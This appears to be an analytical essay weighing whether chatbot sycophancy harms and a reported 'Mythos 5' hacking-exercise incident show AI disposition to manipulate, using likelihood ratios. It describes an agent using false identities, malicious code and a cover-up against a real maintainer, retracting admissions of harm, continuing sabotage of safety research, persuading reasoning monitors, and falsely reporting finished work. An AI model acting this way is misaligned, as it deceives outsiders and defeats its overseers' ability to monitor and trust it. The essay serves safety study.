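Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that its tools' results were fabricated. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model held back mainly by obstacles may attack once it is more capable or the obstacles are smaller.

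XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. Anthropic gave some evidence for this in its September assessment, which reported that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. The institute, however, says it cannot separate the effect of better alignment from that of better test recognition. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

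Both explanations could be partly right, and the size of the improvement also depends on the test. When Anthropic recreated the September case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in roughly 30 percent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1 percent or less in the institute's exercises.

In tests before Mythos 5's release, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but the two differed widely in the institute's exercises. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often if it had been able to continue, which may explain part of the difference.

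### Mythos 5 and GPT-4o compared

The table compares the most serious Mythos 5 run with GPT-4o's conduct in the chat harms. Its first four rows are the tests of deliberate manipulation.

| | GPT-4o in the chat harms | Mythos 5 in the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Served a goal | Not shown; training for approval is enough to explain the flattery | Yes, the assigned task |
| Fitted to the target | Weakly; it built on what users told it, but also praised people who were baiting it | Yes; it researched the project's maintainers |
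| Chose its means | Not shown; no known case of switching tactics to keep a user | Yes; it changed its approach when one failed |
| Depended on concealment | Doubtful; it insisted that a role-play was real | Yes; it used false identities and edited its earlier activity |
| Training pressure | Users' approval, and choosing between versions by users' reactions | Possibly reward for completing tasks; the cause is not established |
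| Who was targeted | Nobody in particular; the people affected were its own users | Outsiders with no part in the test |
| Who noticed | Users, for the April flattery; mostly families, reporters and recovered users, for the delusions | An outside developer, the maintainer, and the institute's security team |
| Outcome | Probably worsened some users' delusions | The maintainer refused, and the institute found no harm |

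The most informative difference is in how the systems chose their methods, because adapting to failure is a sign of planning. Mythos 5 adapted within a single run, moving from permitted methods to malicious code, then to false witnesses, then to a cover-up as each step failed. Williams and colleagues' chatbots also changed methods when a filter blocked them, but only over many rounds of training.

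The system that manipulated on purpose failed, while a chatbot with no known plan helped convince Allan Brooks that he had made a world-changing discovery. The maintainer did not want to accept the code, was used to checking strangers' work, and had other developers looking at the same page. Brooks was alone with a chatbot that told him something he hoped was true. This is only one failed attempt, but it fits the earlier evidence that people do more for an AI when they are already inclined to go along with it. A capable manipulator would therefore probably do better with targets like Brooks than with ones like the maintainer.

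Discovery followed a similar pattern. The maintainer and the outside developer caught the code because it was public. The institute learned of the episode only on 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised action, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran. A private conversation produces neither a public page nor unusual traffic.

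### Deception for an assigned task

Mythos 5 gained nothing from the maintainer's companionship and was not trying to keep anyone talking. According to Infobae, Anthropic found that the model pursued no goals of its own and stayed focused on the task throughout. Even the act that looks most like a conspiracy served that task. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind. This was a crude version of the coordination that an AI recruiting people would need, but the agents shared an aim only because the institute had given them all the same task.

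The incident is therefore not evidence of scheming. The agent was still misaligned, since alignment includes respecting the limits a model has been given, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* points out that the conduct also broke Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

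The AI in this case resembles an employee who wants to finish the job and treats everyone outside it as an obstacle, so it fits neither Cotra's sycophant nor the schemer. This weakens the idea, often assumed in the debate about chatbots, that an AI would need its own agenda before it deliberately manipulated people. A difficult task and an uncooperative person were enough here. By the same reasoning, a company might get a chatbot that manipulates its users without training it on engagement, by instructing a capable agent to stop customers cancelling their subscriptions. Hacking exercises can't show whether current models would deceive customers if given that instruction.

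### Saying that something is harmful and doing it anyway

In the institute's replays, Mythos 5 told the researchers that an attack would harm a real person, but attacked when left to continue from the same notes. Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, showed this gap between what they said and what they did. The exception was Opus 5.5. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

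ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, also described its own misconduct when it wrote Brooks a log of its "gaslighting", but only after he had turned against the theory. Whenever he asked for a reality check during the delusion, it reassured him. Mythos 5, by contrast, gave its answers at the same point in the task at which it attacked. Because a sycophantic model will agree with an accusation as readily as with a boast, ChatGPT's confession is poor evidence that GPT-4o could have recognised the harm earlier.

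The better parallel from the Brooks case is Gemini's response, which dismissed the theory only when Brooks asked about it neutrally. Copies of Mythos 5 likewise recognised real systems when they saw the evidence by itself. In both cases, the model could judge correctly, but the surrounding context kept it from doing so.

The two cases may share part of their cause. Language models continue from the text in their context, including their own earlier output, which probably helped chatbots sustain delusions in the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed. Anthropic measured a comparable effect in the September incident by reminding Mythos 5 that it must not touch systems outside its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last text in its context, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

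Mythos 5 distorted its account of the facts to protect its task, while ChatGPT did so to suit the user. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing if it might be doing harm, it withdrew its earlier admission in 56 percent of cases and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7 percent. ChatGPT gave in and apologised when Brooks challenged it with good counter-arguments. One would expect this difference if training had rewarded Mythos 5 for completing tasks and ChatGPT for gaining approval.

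However, the evidence for this training explanation is indirect. The institute suggests that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, but it had no access to the training. Anthropic had access and found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but these examples did not become more frequent as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

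So in both cases, a model's earlier output can probably outweigh what it would otherwise judge correctly, while different pressures determine how it then behaves. A proper test would apply the institute's Mythos 5 method to GPT-4o. Researchers could pause a delusional conversation at many points, ask one copy of the model whether the next reply would harm the user, and let another copy write it. If the first copy said yes and the second wrote the reply anyway, GPT-4o would show the same gap between judgment and action as Mythos 5. If the first copy said no, GPT-4o's failure would be one of judgment, and its resemblance to Mythos 5 would be superficial.

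The gap also affects how companies should test their models. Asking a model whether it would be wrong to mislead a vulnerable user shows that it can state the rule but gives little assurance that it will follow it. Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic found that monitors which did this would have missed the September incident, because Mythos 5's arguments that nobody real was at risk also persuaded the monitor. Monitors designed to block harmful actions in real time caught such behaviour reliably, but they detect actions such as break-ins, which a chatbot doesn't take when it misleads someone in conversation.

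### What the incident adds to the disposition claim

The Mythos 5 run is much better evidence for the disposition claim than any chat transcript, because it passes all four tests. The claim also requires such conduct in more than one setting. The institute's 100 exercises partly meet this requirement, since they varied the scenario and several models created false identities or tried to influence a human reviewer. Even Opus 4.8, which rarely delivered malicious code, created a false identity in 27 percent of runs and influenced a reviewer in 6 percent. But every exercise was about hacking, where deception is a normal technique, and none took place on the real internet.

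In a different kind of test, UK AISI examined whether models would continue sabotage of AI safety research that was already under way. Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family, did so in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. These results show that some models will continue misconduct outside hacking exercises, but sabotage need not involve manipulating anyone.

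In September, Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In October, it said that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The two statements are compatible if the weakness is general but appears only when a task is hard and a shortcut is tempting.

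The rates also vary too much between models to support a single statement about AI systems. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the incident, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The disposition claim is therefore well supported for one model in one kind of work and weakly supported for several others. The incident provides hardly any direct evidence about an AI talking to its own user when no task requires it to deceive that user.

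## How far the chat harms should change an estimate

The chat harms fail most of the tests of deliberate manipulation that the Mythos 5 run passes, but they could still be weak evidence about such manipulation. The same cases can be strong evidence for another claim. We can use probability theory to work out how much they should change someone's confidence in each claim.

### Likelihood ratios

An observation supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, the two probabilities matter only through this ratio. An event that is almost certain if a claim is true is therefore no evidence for the claim if the event is just as certain when the claim is false.

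To apply the ratio, one converts an estimate to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. Soares (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, states this as prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds, where "prior" and "posterior" mean before and after the observation. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone gives the disposition claim a 10 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If AI systems were inclined to manipulate people, harms like those of 2025 would be very likely, say 90 percent. Without that inclination, they would be nearly as likely, say 80 percent, because training on users' approval is enough to produce flattery. Multiplying the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, gives 1.125 to 9, or 1 to 8, so the estimate rises to about 11 percent.

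Suppose the same person gives the route claim a 30 percent chance, which is odds of 3 to 7. If conversation can move people to serious harm, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, cases like Allan Brooks's are again 90 percent likely. If it can't, they are, say, 10 percent likely. The ratio of these likelihoods is 9, so the odds become 27 to 7 and the estimate rises to about 79 percent.

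The table repeats these results and adds two for people who would dispute that last 10 percent.

| Claim | Estimate before | Chance of the harms if true | Chance of the harms if false | Ratio | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition claim | 10% | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% |
| Route claim | 30% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% |
| Route claim, if illness would have produced many such reports anyway | 30% | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 44% |
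| Narrower claim that conversation can lead people into serious acts they would otherwise reject | 30% | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |

Whether users would have become ill anyway affects the figure in the fourth column. That figure should be well above 10 percent for press reports of psychotic people who used chatbots, because such people would exist even if chatbots influenced nobody. It should be lower for logs in which someone acts on a chatbot's advice. Both kinds of evidence add little support to the narrower claim, since the chatbots were mostly following their users' lead, and a chatbot that can only amplify would produce the same cases.

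Having many cases doesn't make the evidence for the disposition claim strong. If 20 transcripts each had a ratio of 1.125, multiplying them would increase the odds more than tenfold and raise the estimate from 10 to 54 percent. But multiplying is valid only if the cases are independent once we assume the claim is true or assume it is false. Many of these cases involve a single model, GPT-4o. Once we know that it flattered one user into a delusion, we should expect a second transcript like the first, whatever its motives were.

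### How risk can rise while the motive stays in doubt

The risk of successful manipulation depends on how likely it is that a manipulative AI exists and how likely such an AI would be to succeed. Suppose someone puts the first chance at 5 percent and the second at 20 percent. The risk is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent. After learning about the chat harms, this person decides that conversation is more powerful and companies' checks are weaker than they had thought, and raises the chance of success to 50 percent. The risk is now 2.5 percent, although the estimated chance that a manipulative AI exists is still 5 percent.

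If we also apply the small update on disposition, the 5 percent rises to about 5.6 percent and the total risk rises to 2.8 percent. Most of the increase in total risk still comes from the higher chance that manipulation succeeds. Someone who fully accepts the product-failure reading can therefore still reasonably become more worried about manipulation.

How much the chat harms should raise an estimate depends on what a manipulative AI would need people to do. Raising the chance of success from 20 to 50 percent is easier to defend if the AI needs to change opinions or recruit sympathisers than if it needs people to do things they find abhorrent. The chance of success can also fall. If better monitoring reduced it from 50 to 30 percent, the risk would be 1.5 percent.

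The blogger Zvi makes an informal version of this argument in *AI Craziness Notes*. Zvi sees no plot in the chatbot cases, and little or no intention of any kind, but finds that only partly comforting because the cases show what happens while AI systems are still not very capable. Future systems could be better at influencing people and could also have a reason to do it.

### The argument that no developer intended this

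Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, think the chat harms are important for a different reason. They are concerned because chatbots fed people's delusions while seeming to know better, and kept doing so while their developers tried to stop it. They make this argument in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page from the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and deny that they are reasoning from small harms now to large harms later.

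They illustrate this with a man called John. John agrees that it is wrong to inflame psychosis, and that telling an unstable friend he is a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe would inflame it. He then says that to his unstable friends. Nobody should give John a great deal of power, whether or not his friends would have broken down without him. So the objection that users would have become ill anyway, which matters so much for the route claim, doesn't weaken this argument.

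Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the models do not look strategic. When ChatGPT had a hedge fund manager under its influence, it did not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. They also treat the apparent harm to healthy people as only slight evidence about how easily AI could manipulate such people. They claim that training gives AI systems drives nobody chose and that a much more capable system with such drives would be dangerous, but they do not claim that the chatbots manipulated anyone deliberately. On that view, the chat harms would be evidence about how future systems may come to have bad aims, which is closer to the training claim than to the disposition claim.

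The comparison with John assumes that ChatGPT could use its knowledge when it needed to. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in another part of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, that it might not have been able to. A model might know how to treat a psychotic person when someone asks, but have trouble using that knowledge six hours into a conversation with one. Brooks's case fits this explanation well, because Gemini's verdict on his theory depended on the context. They also suggest that ChatGPT may be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction, a certain upbeat rhythm in users' replies, or more probably a mixture too peculiar to guess at. The transcripts are about equally likely under each of these explanations.

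The other half of the argument, that developers tried hard and failed, was stronger when it was written in August 2025 than it is now. OpenAI did try to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, but it also brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and kept it for another six months. Because OpenAI was ambivalent about removing the behaviour, its persistence is weaker evidence that the company couldn't remove it.

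### Whether training worked as designed

A writer on an online forum drew nearly the opposite lesson in the summer of 2025. The writer argued that chatbots that encourage delusions are giving people what they respond to, much as doomscrolling and addictive mobile games do, and that human feedback had worked, though not in the way anyone hoped. One companion bot from the AI company xAI behaved like a jealous lover because its written instructions were to be extremely jealous. On this view, the chatbots are much closer to sharing human values than to the standard example of an AI with alien goals, which turns everything into paperclips.

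GPT-4o's flattery is slightly better evidence that training produces roughly what it rewards than that it produces strange drives only loosely connected to the reward. On the first view, flattery was close to inevitable once users' ratings entered the reward, with a probability of perhaps 90 percent. On the second, it was one of many possible outcomes, with a probability of perhaps 60 percent. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio of 1.5 in favour of the first view.

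Knowing that a chatbot did what training rewarded is less reassuring than it sounds, because Williams and colleagues' chatbots did so too, and training rewarded them for picking out users who could be exploited. The forum writer conceded that a small gap between what people react to and what is good for them grows as systems become more capable, and that a competent scheming AI might still surprise everyone.

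Comparing models trained in different ways could help show whether training for approval causes these harms. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, points to tests by the researcher Tim Hua in August 2025, in which Kimi K2 fed delusions least often. Its developer, Moonshot, had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on its own critiques, rather than training it to flatter people. We would expect this result if approval training caused the harms. But Kimi K2 is only one model and differs from the others in many ways, and rankings change with the simulated user. Zvi notes that Claude Sonnet 4 did well in Hua's tests, where the users were in distress, and badly on another test, Spiral-Bench, whose users were more like amateur theorists.

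The spiral personas fit Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than flattery does because, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nothing in GPT-4o's training rewarded talk of spirals. S.K. calls the model's obsession with them an alien drive that nobody has properly explained. If the spiral talk is only a habit of style, it shows that training has unplanned effects, but not that those effects include goals.

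In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the word "alien". They are responding to a list of six cases in MIRI's supplement, including the flattering update and the users driven to psychosis. They argue that humans do everything on the list, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They add that such behaviour is rare. S.K. replies that human drives are little reassurance, since ordinary human drives did not prevent the Nazis from coming to power.

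The reply is simpler for the disposition claim. People flatter their bosses to get promoted and deceive customers to make a sale. If AI systems have acquired human drives, deliberate manipulation is one behavior to expect from them.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers another answer to MIRI. It accepts that AI motives may be alien but argues that they are dangerous mainly in a system that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. On this view, developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which can have some odd motives without causing a catastrophe. The chat harms are a mixed result by this standard, because GPT-4o showed no sign of long-term goals but also didn't reliably follow instructions. It was sycophantic even though OpenAI's own Model Spec included an instruction to avoid sycophancy.

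### Everyday failures at work

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a different kind of failure in newer models. He gave long, difficult projects mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They played down problems, and on very hard tasks they quite commonly cheated without making that clear. In one case, a model ran a script to set up new machines, saw it fail, and reported the job done.

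Greenblatt calls this misalignment and thinks it would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it, but he does not attribute it to a coherent goal or to sabotage. In his view, training has rewarded work that looks good to whoever grades it, which has left the models with a jumble of habits and motivated reasoning that produces such work. When he asked a model directly whether it had completed everything, it usually admitted at once that it had not.

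He acknowledges that his reasoning applies only partly to the chat harms. He thinks apparent success-seeking in recent models is closely related to cases where people come to believe they and an AI have achieved something important. But he guesses that much of what happened with older models, especially GPT-4o, came from the models playing along with the user's mood, and that this is mostly a separate problem.

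Brooks's transcript seems to contain some of both. ChatGPT played along with the story that Brooks was a lone genius, but it also wrote programs to test the theory, made little headway and reported success. Greenblatt complains of the same behavior. The reports of success may have done more to convince Brooks than the praise did, because they looked like results.

The part of the argument about checking carries over best. Greenblatt expects companies to fix failures that are easy to notice and measure, because customers complain about them, but he expects similar failures to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work. Few judgments about a model's work are harder than whether a conversation left someone wiser or only more pleased. If he is right, blatant flattery should become rare while subtler kinds survive.

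### A theory that survives every result

Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to make AI-induced psychosis less common. They wrote that a successful patch would hide the weirdness without removing its source, and that further fixes would suppress one problem only to bring up another. To critics, this looks like a theory that no evidence could refute. Barnett and colleagues accuse the two of explaining evidence only after it arrives, and compare their reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

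This objection is partly right, as likelihood ratios show. If an observation would raise the probability of a theory, failing to make that observation must lower it, and the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to the theory that training produces deep, unintended drives. They think sycophancy would persist for a year with 60 percent probability if the theory is true and 30 percent if it is false. Their estimate should then rise to about 46 percent if sycophancy persists and fall to about 20 percent if it is fixed within the year.

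| Result after a year | Chance of this result | Estimate afterwards | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy persists | 39% | 46% | 18% |
| Companies repair it | 61% | 20% | 12% |

The contributions add up to the original 30 percent. Nobody can plan to become more confident whichever way the result turns out.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not quite break this rule, because they say only that repair would not count against their theory, not that it would confirm it. But then persistence cannot count in the theory's favour, because if repair is equally likely whether or not the theory is true, so is persistence. Since they did treat months of failed fixes as evidence for the theory, to be consistent they have to accept that a quick and lasting repair would be at least some evidence against it.

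Pessimists have a better defence in their prediction of whack-a-mole, in which each fix leaves or creates related problems, because that prediction can fail. If iteration works as well as Barnett and colleagues say it did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, related problems should shrink together. The pessimists' theory is harder to test for AI systems clever enough to fake good behaviour, because it then predicts the same observations as we would see if the fixes had worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if they give different probabilities to some possible observation. Where they don't, the evidence favours neither side, and optimists depend on their starting estimates as much as pessimists do.

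A theory that is hard to test may still be true, but great confidence in it needs some other justification. Greenblatt shows how a pessimist can make predictions that are easier to test. He gave about a 70 percent chance that the failures he described would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and about a 45 percent chance that they would be virtually gone. He expected similar failures to persist on work that is very hard to check. Readers will be able to check the first two forecasts in April 2027.

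### Repair, repeated lapses or concealment

Abram Demski, who argued that GPT-4o had in effect resisted its own shutdown, also described three possible futures. In the first, AI companies have learned from these harms, and training against them improves as quickly as everything else in AI. In the second, companies keep taking roughly as much risk as they can without causing a public outcry, and occasionally lapse. In the third, newer models only appear safer because they can detect when someone is watching, and they use persuasion less often but more selectively.

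| What to look at | Repair | Repeated lapses | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that caused a scandal | Improves and stays improved | Improves after the scandal | Improves |
| Related behaviour on unfamiliar tests | Improves too | Remains common | Improves if the model recognises the test |
| Real conversations | Match the tests | Match the tests | Are worse than the tests, at least for selected users |

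The first row cannot distinguish between the three futures. Delusion and self-harm caused the scandals, and newer models handle both better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, through both the ChatGPT app and the API. In the app, GPT-5 reinforced delusions about a third as strongly as GPT-4o and escalated them about a sixth as strongly.

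Results on related behaviour are more informative and less encouraging. In the same comparison, GPT-5 was still about half as sycophantic as GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found that GPT-5 behaved much more like its predecessor when the conversation began as open-ended intellectual exploration than when it began with signs of mania or psychosis. Brooks's conversation, which began with a question about pi, was of the first kind.

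*DelusionEval* (2026) measured behaviour linked to delusions in many models. The table gives the rates, in percent, for two generations of Google's Gemini.

| Behaviour | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitates self-harm | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Facilitates violence | 13.2 | 4.6 |
| Endorses a delusion | 59.8 | 32.1 |
| Claims a unique connection with the user | 21.5 | 12.0 |
| Misrepresents its sentience | 56.3 | 50.2 |
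| Expresses platonic affinity | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 58.2 | 59.2 |

The problems are not shrinking together. The behaviour most likely to end in a lawsuit fell furthest, while romantic interest did not fall at all. This pattern alone doesn't show that Google acted only to avoid bad publicity, because a company that cared about users' welfare would also start with self-harm.

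Ordinary sycophancy also remains common in recent models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. Their sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26 to 64 percent, and five of the eight failed in roughly half of cases or more. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them colder towards users who deserved sympathy. The rate of this unwarranted coldness rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent in Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.9 to 15.5 percent in GPT-6 Astra. This looks like a case where fixing one fault makes another worse, but a line of instructions is a much cruder remedy than retraining, and coldness is hardly the sort of hidden drive that MIRI has in mind.

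These failures are also evidence against concealment. A model hiding its persuasive abilities from testers should do well on a test of sycophancy, and these models did badly. The evidence is limited, because such a model might hide only what would get it retrained and leave ordinary flattery visible.

Suppose someone initially gave repair a 45 percent chance, repeated lapses 45 percent and concealment 10 percent. They judge that this pattern, with dangerous behaviour down sharply and flattery still common, would have a 20 percent chance under repair, 60 percent under repeated lapses and 30 percent under concealment. Multiplying each starting figure by its likelihood and rescaling to add up to 100 gives about 23 percent for repair, 69 percent for repeated lapses and 8 percent for concealment. Someone who expects repairs to take several years would give the pattern a higher chance under repair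 and end up less pessimistic.

In this example, the probability of Concealment falls only slightly, and Concealment is the future in which the disposition claim matters most. Greenblatt illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary places: Easyland, where AI systems are not scheming, and Lurkville, where they are scheming but have not been caught. The two look the same from outside. He adds that we could still know we were in Easyland if the systems were not capable enough to scheme without being detected. GPT-4o almost certainly was not that capable, given how openly it flattered people who were mocking it. This argument weakens as models get better at recognising tests and evading monitors, though we would expect both skills to grow with general ability even in a model that was not scheming.

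The most useful evidence would come from the last row of the table of futures. When OpenAI released GPT-5, sycophancy had fallen by about as much in real conversations as in tests. This counts against concealment in that model, if the grader could recognise subtler flattery. Repeating the comparison for each new model would be more informative if OpenAI also looked separately at users a manipulator would have reason to target, such as people who are dependent on the chatbot or who work at AI companies.
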